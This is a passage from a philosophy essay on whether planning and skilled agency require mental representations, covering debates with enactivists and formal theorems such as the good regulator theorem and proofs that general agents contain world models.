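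A decision could instead create a new disposition immediately. Schlosser concedes that this may be all that happens when you decide to invite a friend to dinner the next time you see her at work, because the decision specifies both a cue and an act. But the decision to go somewhere with beautiful beaches specifies neither, so he thinks there is no particular disposition for you to acquire.

Apart from dynamical systems theory, the remaining suggestion is that people first learn an ability with others and then internalise it, as children count on their fingers before they count in their heads. Schlosser replies that children seem to need some ability to plan with others before they can join in such activities, which is a version of the circularity problem for practices. His main objection is that an internalised ability must be either a representation or a disposition. Anti-representationalists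 can't accept that it is a representation, and he has already argued that dispositions cannot explain planning.

Schlosser's argument against dispositions is too quick, because a single disposition can show itself in many ways. Someone who has decided on a beach holiday becomes more likely to read an advertisement for Crete, to ask her manager for a week off and to turn down a wedding invitation for the middle of April. His best answer is that these acts have nothing in common except their bearing on the holiday, and that we could never finish listing them. We need to know what her plan is for to predict that she will look for a ferry if the airline goes bankrupt, or cross a resort off her list if she reads that a storm has washed away its beach.

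By Bennett's criterion, it is worth describing her by the content of her plan because that content unifies these acts. But Dennett could accept this without supposing that any particular state inside her represents the holiday. Schlosser must also claim that such a state explains the pattern, and he supports this mainly by arguing that the alternatives fail.

### Intentions as attractors

Dynamical systems theory seems better suited to explaining a pattern with no fixed list of parts. In 2011 Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero applied it to intentions, discussing an experiment in which people played a simple video game with a mouse. In their view, the player, the mouse and the object on the screen form a single system, so no representation has to connect the player with the game. They take the player's intention to be a pattern that constrains the parts of this system during play, not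 an internal state or a separate cause of what she does.

Schlosser objects that an intention of this kind exists only as part of the action, whereas you can intend in January to travel in April. Intentions that people never carry out are even harder to explain this way. *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap* (James and Froese, 2025) cites studies which found that people fail to act on their intentions about half the time. If an intention were only a pattern in the action, these people would have had no intention to act on.

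Schlosser then tries to improve the theory by suggesting that an intention might be an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle towards, and that it might change as the plan develops. He argues that this leads to another dilemma. The attractor could belong to the system formed by a person and her surroundings, but she may make the plan in a kitchen, develop it on a bus and carry it out at an airport, and he thinks that no such system lasts long enough to hold it. If the attractor is instead a state of the person, it would have to last for months, have a content as general as "somewhere with beautiful beaches", and have further attractors beneath it for the flight and the hotel. Schlosser concludes that such a state would be a mental representation.

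An anti-representationalist could challenge either half of this dilemma. Some things stay with a person from the kitchen to the airport, such as her phone and her travelling companion. Schlosser treats dispositions and representations as competing explanations, but some philosophers think that having an intention just is having a complicated set of dispositions. On that view, an attractor could be a disposition and still have content. The second challenge would preserve the dynamical explanation of planning, but not the claim that planning requires no representations.

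### Plans and skilled coping

Most anti-representationalists are more modest. Like Dreyfus, they accept that plans are mental representations and deny only that skilled coping requires representations. Schlosser argues that this position is unstable. People usually drive, type or play chords to carry out a plan. Even when someone goes for a walk on impulse, she usually does so only if it fits her other plans. Plans therefore help to explain skilled coping. If plans are representations, then representations help to explain it too, which the modest view denies.

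Dreyfus saw the difficulty and suggested that plans "simply trigger" coping, which then proceeds without them. Schlosser replies that a trigger is still part of the explanation, and that plans also seem to guide coping throughout. For example, a driver on her way to the airport may slow down when she realises she has an hour to spare.

A better defence of the modest view draws on Watt's governor. Suppose a factory manager plans to spin finer thread next week, so an engineer adjusts the governor to run the engine more slowly. The plan is a representation and helps to explain the engine's new speed, but it does not follow that the governor uses a representation to keep the engine at that speed. Similarly, a plan to catch a flight can explain why a woman is driving to the airport even if nothing in her represents the angle of the steering wheel. The modest view is inconsistent only if its defenders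 claim that no part of the explanation of skilled coping may mention a representation, which they need not do.

Those who explain planning without representations would still have to explain how a plan makes a driver slow down. Schlosser thinks representationalists like himself can do this more easily, because plans and motor schemata both represent outcomes. But representationalists still have to solve Butterfill and Sinigaglia's problem of how to connect plans with motor schemata, so their advantage is smaller than he suggests.

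### Intentions as self-directed talk

Schlosser wrote that anti-representationalists had not offered even a sketch of how to explain planning. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin have since provided one. They begin with conversation, in which people use words to regulate one another. A child who learns to do this also learns to regulate herself. Later, while enjoying lunch with a friend, she can remind herself of an appointment and get up to leave. Someone who wants a burrito from across town can tell himself to do his errands first.

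On this account, self-directed speech changes what people notice and what attracts them. Once a woman has decided to save for a house, an invitation to a new restaurant appeals to her less. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin argue that her intention is this process, continuing over months or years, rather than a representation that directs it. They think people speak of intentions as inner things with content because their linguistic practices encourage them to. A sentence can represent something once she has produced it, but they don't think it follows that she used representations to produce it.

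The proposal weakens Schlosser's argument, since he inferred from the lack of a plausible rival explanation that planning needs representations. It also explains why one set of affordances matters to a person more than another, which the example of the 17.30 train left out. But it does not explain why the reminder comes when it does. The woman at lunch has to say "I have an appointment" at about the right time, and nothing on the table prompts her. If her earlier decision has left a trace that produces the reminder, that trace carries the plan from the decision to the reminder, and we still have to ask whether it is a representation.

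Another difficulty is that some animals provide for the future without language. Self-directed speech may explain how people plan for retirement, but it can't be the source of all such behaviour. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin acknowledge evidence that some apes, monkeys and birds of the crow family plan ahead. In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues kept western scrub-jays on alternate mornings in a room where they got breakfast and a room where they did not. When the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds pine nuts to store one evening, the birds put more of them in the room without breakfast.

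Hutto and Myin could respond to Schlosser more simply. They accept that people who have learned to talk have thoughts with content, so they could say that a plan for April is such a thought. Adult planning would then be no counterexample to their view that basic minds lack content. But they would still have to answer Schlosser's question about how such a plan guides the basic abilities used to carry it out.

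### Could a calendar carry the plan?

Schlosser assumes that whatever connects a decision with the later action must be a state of the agent. Suppose Ruth decides in January to go to Crete in April. She sets her phone to remind her on 1 March to book the flights, and then she forgets about the holiday altogether. On 1 March the phone buzzes and she books them. Between the decision and the booking, only her phone stored this part of the plan.

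James and Froese argue that people rely on such arrangements much more than they realise. When the painter Francis Bacon returned to his studio after an interruption, they write, the half-finished canvas and the colour on his palette would bring him back to the stage he had reached. Similarly, someone who wants to draw more often can buy an expensive notebook and leave it where she will see it. They call this loading one's surroundings with intentions. They suggest that a person who means to eat well but keeps a kitchen full of junk food faces a conflict between two intentions, her own and the one loaded into the kitchen.

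That last description goes too far. A cupboard full of crisps makes it likely that she will eat crisps, even if nobody intended that. The notebook is different because she bought it for a purpose, but it will prompt someone to draw only if they know or can guess what it is for. James and Froese explicitly set aside the question of what intentions are, so their paper is better evidence about what helps people carry out plans than about whether plans are representations.

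A promise can also keep a plan going. If Ruth loses interest in February, she may still go because Colin is counting on her and would be entitled to complain. In that case, part of the stability that Bratman attributes to intentions comes from another person. But Colin can hold her to the plan only if he remembers it, so an anti-representationalist would have to explain his memory instead of hers.

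The reminder on Ruth's phone does not depend on anyone's memory, but it is a representation, because it is about flights and would be wrong if she had entered the wrong month. Facchin observes that no anti-representationalist, as far as he knows, has denied that public representations such as pictures and stop signs exist. Ruth's phone is therefore evidence that a plan need not be in someone's head, but not that a plan can do without representations. Degenaar and Myin suggest that sophisticated thinking might involve only public symbols, and that people who have learned to use them might think without any symbols present, either outside or inside the head. Their suggestion fits Ruth while she has her phone. If she lost it and still turned down a meeting in April, they would have to explain what made her do so.

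Facchin responds that the information people need for representation-hungry tasks is usually available in their surroundings. This is true of much of what a traveller needs to know, such as flight times and prices. But the airline's website lists thousands of flights, and it doesn't show which one suits Ruth's holiday with Colin. She has to remember that or have recorded it somewhere.

An experiment with children suggests that a clock can replace only part of what a person does to time an action. In 1985 Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner asked children aged ten and fourteen to take cupcakes out of an oven after half an hour, and let them play a video game while they waited. In their own homes, the children typically checked the clock often at first, then rarely, then increasingly often as the half-hour ended. The clock saved them from keeping track of the exact time, but it didn't make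 them look more often towards the end. Something in the children did that, even while they were playing. An enactivist can call it a rhythm or a readiness instead of a representation, but it kept them responding to cupcakes that were out of sight and not yet done.

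## Must a successful agent contain a model of its world?

The children waiting for their cupcakes must have kept track of the oven somehow, even while playing. So far, the case that they represented it has rested on the lack of a better explanation. A mathematical proof that a certain kind of task can't be done without a model of one's surroundings would be stronger, because it would imply that anyone who succeeds at such a task has one. Since 1970, several researchers have claimed to prove something like this.

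### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

The best-known attempt to show that a successful agent must contain a model of its world comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system to control some outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant, and the hunter's brain has to compensate for the wind and the angle of the bird's flight. They concluded that the best regulator of a system is a model of that system, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

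Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcome varies. Their measure is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each outcome z. If a room always ends up at the same temperature, the entropy is zero. If it is equally likely to end up at either of two temperatures, the entropy is one bit. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible, so a heating system that always leaves the room at 100 degrees is optimal.

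Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its actions are a function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby counted any such regulator as a model of the system.

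This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof assumes the regulator is given the system's state. A device that copied its input to its output could therefore count as a model without inferring anything. So the theorem does not show that the hunter's brain contains anything like a model of the pheasant.

Wentworth proved a stronger result under stricter conditions. The regulator receives some information early and some later, and has to store what it needs from the early information until it acts. The later information determines which of many tasks it must perform. If the regulator would perform every task optimally and stores as little as possible, what it stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities that the early information supports.

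Suppose a woman looks in her fridge in the morning and learns at the supermarket that evening who is coming to dinner. To buy the right food for any guest, she has to remember everything about the fridge that could affect her choice. If remembering takes effort, she should remember nothing else. The fridge is out of sight when she needs the information, as in the representation-hungry cases, so this result is more relevant to planning than Conant and Ashby's. But people rarely act optimally or use as little memory as possible. An enactivist could also accept that her memory carries this information but deny that it has content.

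### A regulator with ascribed beliefs

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about every good regulator, but it redefines what it means to have a model. The paper describes an agent with an internal state x in an environment with a state y. At each step, x determines the agent's action a. The environment then changes and sends a signal s to the agent's sensors, and the agent moves to a new state, u(x, s).

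An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the combinations of x and y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then use R to ascribe beliefs to the agent:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

In other words, an agent in state x believes that the environment is in one of the states that R combines with x. For these beliefs to count, they have to change as a careful reasoner's would. From its old belief, its action and the signal, such a reasoner could work out which states the environment might now be in. The agent's new belief must allow for all of them:

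update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The new belief may also allow for other states, because Virgo and colleagues let the agent forget details. They proved that, for a given G and R, an agent is a good regulator exactly when the ascribed beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met.

A thermostat has to keep a room between 63 and 67 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heating is on and falls by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor sends a signal only at 67, which turns the heating off, and at 63, which turns it on. R therefore pairs "on" with temperatures from 63 to 66, and "off" with temperatures from 64 to 67. While the heating is on, an observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 63 and 66 degrees. When the signal comes at 67, a perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the thermostat only switches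 to "off", so the observer can say only that it believes the room is between 64 and 67. This belief is consistent with the signal because the range includes 67.

Under the theorem, a doorstop also has beliefs. It has only one state, so it always believes that the door is in one of the positions in R. This belief satisfies the updating rule because a door in R now will still be in R at the next step. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

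Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses to identify a culprit among four suspects. At first her state is consistent with any of the four being guilty. After she finds muddy boots, it is consistent only with the cook or the gardener being guilty, and after she talks to a neighbour, only the cook. Her beliefs change with what she learns and affect whom she questions next, so Virgo and colleagues describe her as highly "intertwined" with her environment. They have no measure of this yet, but the thermostat, with its two possible beliefs, is clearly much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

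Enactivists have little to object to in the theorem, because it restates a fact about how an agent and its environment change together as a statement about beliefs, without adding any mechanism to the agent. Virgo and colleagues say that their models arise from the dynamics and are not meant to explain them, and they suggest a connection with the enactivist idea of sense-making. An organism that only regulates itself still has a model, in their sense, of its environment.

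However, the observer has to choose where the agent ends, what counts as success and which set R to use. Enactivists would say that an organism's need to maintain itself settles what counts as success. Virgo and colleagues think one could perhaps make this precise by letting the good set contain all the states in which the organism still exists. The observer would still have to choose where the agent ends and which R to use.

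The ascribed beliefs can also be false if the observer bases them on the agent's normal environment instead of its actual one. A desert ant that walks home on stilts could then count as believing that the nest is farther away than it is. This allows for error, as any account of content must, but the ant is wrong only because the observer chose to judge it by how ants normally walk.

### Too many beliefs for one behaviour

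Virgo and colleagues' theorem is part of a wider attempt to express Dennett's intentional stance in mathematics. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as something that receives signals and produces actions, and ask which goals and beliefs would make its behaviour optimal. They found that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the mathematics.

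We can make any system's behaviour look ideal for some goal if we ascribe to it the belief that doing anything else would make success permanently impossible. For example, we could say that a falling stone has a goal and believes it will fail unless it falls exactly as it does. So we cannot identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is ideal for some goal.

Dennett would reply that we should take the intentional stance only when it helps us predict what a system will do. McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework lacks this requirement and does not yet give us a way to tell which ascriptions are better than others. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had deliberately replaced Dennett's comparison of predictions with a test of consistency. They ask whether a system's physical dynamics fit an interpretation in which it has beliefs and acts optimally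 for its goal. This test is more precise than Dennett's, but passing it gives us less reason to adopt the interpretation.

McGregor and colleagues also found that behaviour can be a poor guide to belief even when the agent is rational. Suppose Ruth sends Colin a message that has a 90% chance of reaching him, and she will get no receipt. If she cares only that he gets it at least once, it makes sense to send it again, because the second attempt matters only if the first failed. An observer could therefore explain why she resends it by saying that she believes the first message was lost, although she thinks it probably arrived. In their framework, one consistent way to update an ascribed belief is to take account of what the agent has done and sensed, and also to assume that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. The observer can avoid that assumption by describing the task so that only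 the first success counts, and can then say that Ruth thinks the first message probably arrived.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that capable agents must have learned something about the real world, regardless of what an observer might ascribe to them. They reject Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence because a regulator that did the same thing in every state could satisfy it. They describe Brooks as holding that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations, and they argue that this cannot be true of agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals.

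They define a world model as a set of estimates of transition probabilities. A transition probability P is the chance that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

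The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and it can include alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. If the agent has a failure rate δ, its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

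To find P, Richens and colleagues give the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot might call a lift that comes only some of the time. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and the lift then comes at most k times in 10 calls, or if it raises its right arm and the lift then comes more than k times. The arm it raises shows which result it is aiming for. Increasing k makes the first result easier to achieve and the second harder.

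If P is 0.3, the lift has about a 38% chance of coming at most twice in 10 calls, and about a 65% chance of coming at most three times. A perfect agent will therefore raise its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when k is 3 or more. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of P, 0.3. An experimenter can recover a model of the whole environment by asking similar questions about every action in every state.

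An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each call adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so 25 calls give a depth of 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the error at n = 51 is at most about 0.14. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at n = 51 could be 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so an agent can do well without having learned about such events.

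Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, puts no limits on any single transition probability. To get food with one press of one of two levers, a rat needs to know only which lever is more likely to deliver it. If it chooses the left one, the chances of food could be 90% for the left lever and 80% for the right, or 2% and 1%.

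### How much does a single-purpose agent know?

We can still learn something about the rat's levers from its choice. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much we can learn about an environment from an agent that is optimal for one fixed reward. Suppose the environment has N states with m possible actions in each, and before observing the agent we treat all transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning the agent's policy then gives us exactly N log m bits of information about the environment.

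There are mᴺ possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. This is because swapping the effects of two actions in one state produces an equally likely environment, and the best policy changes to match. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mᴺ of them.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used, this comes to about 46 bits. A complete model would need 1,900 probabilities. So a system that is very good at one thing may have a policy that reveals only a tiny part of what a general agent's policy reveals. Harwood and colleagues stress that their result does not show in what form a system holds this information.

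### Chance, blindness and partial competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their surroundings. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between two alternatives by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about P. Randomness also weakens the bound. With P = 0.5, no failures and 25 calls, the guaranteed maximum error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

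Cifuentes also found a simpler set of questions for agents that don't act at random. We could ask the robot to choose between the lift coming once and the lift failing to come several times in a row. If a perfect robot prefers three failures to one arrival, but one arrival to four failures, then P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The result about partly observed worlds covers even an agent for which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that after its first choice, such an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random. With no time limit, it will eventually make every attempt it needs. It may succeed without ever finding out, because the goals refer to states it cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the world. We therefore learn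 little from this result about how an ordinary creature copes with what it can't see.

Real agents are also better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no suboptimal, deterministic agent that responds only to the current state can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every depth. Small shortcomings can add up quickly. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 steps in a row has only about 37% of the best possible chance of overall success.

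Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Where the agent does well enough on the relevant goals, its policy determines an accurate estimate of that transition. Where it does not, they show that a model built to fit its behaviour will not match the real world. This is a more realistic picture of people, who may understand their own kitchen well but the lift at work poorly.

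### Information in a policy and content the agent uses

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a world model. They acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains. Hutto and Myin can accept the theorem with these limits. Similarly, an ecologist can infer past rainfall from a tree's rings even though the tree does not use them to record the weather.

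An agent's policy is the full pattern of what the agent would do in every situation, given every goal, not something inside the agent. In principle, a robot could have the right policy because its designers stored a separate answer for each case. An experimenter could still recover P from the robot's answers, although no part of the robot stood for P or was used to predict the lift.

The best reply is that such a robot could not be built. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a list of answers would soon be too long for any physical system to store. An agent of limited size that does well on all these goals has to work out its answers from something more compact, and estimates of how the world behaves are an obvious candidate. This is a good argument for internal models in very general agents, but it depends on the list being too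 long to store. The theorem needs only a small selection of goals, and a robot could store answers to those.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and colleagues describe studies in which experimenters alter the features inside a neural network that seem to represent the world, then check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced a model's internal features for Texas with those for California. Such experiments give better evidence of the content an agent uses than any pattern in its answers does.

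The theorem is even less help on whether an agent needs to represent its goals, because it assumes that the agent receives goals and responds appropriately to them. An agent that had to call the lift 25 times would need some way to keep to that goal until it finished. Richens and colleagues do not say what form this takes. It could be a written instruction that the agent keeps rereading, like the reminder on Ruth's phone.

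### Do habits and ant colonies meet the assumptions?

Brooks's robot Herbert collected drink cans and could not take on a new goal when someone asked, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem does threaten Brooks's larger hope, as Richens and colleagues describe it, that robots of this kind could eventually do everything intelligent creatures do.

A habit fails to meet the assumptions for a similar reason. If Maria turns left at the lights whether she wants to go to her old house or her new one, her turn doesn't depend on her goal, so varying the goal reveals nothing. By Harwood and colleagues' measure, a fixed choice between two turns carries at most one bit of information about the roads, and in Maria's case that information was out of date.

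Maria comes much closer to meeting the assumptions than her habit does. She can drive to the airport, pick up her son on the way or find another route if a road is closed. If she succeeds at enough goals of this kind, her policy encodes much about the roads. But the theorem concerns everything she would do across many goals. It does not show that she used this information when she turned left on Tuesday, so it is compatible with both sides' explanations of that turn.

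Ant colonies also do not take goals as inputs. An experimenter can change the nests on offer, but she can't ask a colony to prefer a worse nest, or to use the long branch of a bridge exactly three times. Harwood and colleagues' result doesn't require a range of goals, but it applies only to agents with an optimal policy, and the Argentine ants that kept to the long branch did not have one.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem is much less demanding. An observer can ascribe beliefs to a colony if it stays within some set of good states, such as those in which it has a sound nest and enough workers. These beliefs may be less trivial than the doorstop's, because a colony changes as scouts gather at a new site. But a thermostat's beliefs also change, so changing beliefs are no evidence that the colony combines what different ants have learned.

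### Can ascribed beliefs explain what an agent does?

An intentional explanation has to show why an agent did one thing rather than another. The beliefs we ascribe to a thermostat don't show this, because an observer can work them out only if she already knows when the heating switches on and off.

Ascribing beliefs is more useful for a general agent than for a doorstop, which has only one task. An observer can work out how reliable the robot thinks the lift is by watching which arm it raises, and then predict whether it will take the stairs when it has to deliver a parcel quickly. The prediction will be good only if the robot is also competent at delivering parcels. But what the observer learned from one task helps her predict behaviour in another, and Dennett thinks this sort of benefit justifies talk of beliefs.

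Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their method for agents with false beliefs. They assume that the agent does well according to its own world model, rather than in the real world, and use the same questions to recover that model. This is closer to everyday explanation, which has to cover a man who goes to the fridge for gnocchi that someone else has eaten. However, this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

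For a realist who holds the causal theory, an agent does not have beliefs just because ascribing them predicts its behaviour. Suppose one robot chooses between the lift and the stairs by using an estimate of how often the lift comes, and another by looking up a stored answer. If they have the same policy, an observer can ascribe the same beliefs to both and make the same predictions. But when they take the stairs, only the first does so because of a state that carries information about the lift.
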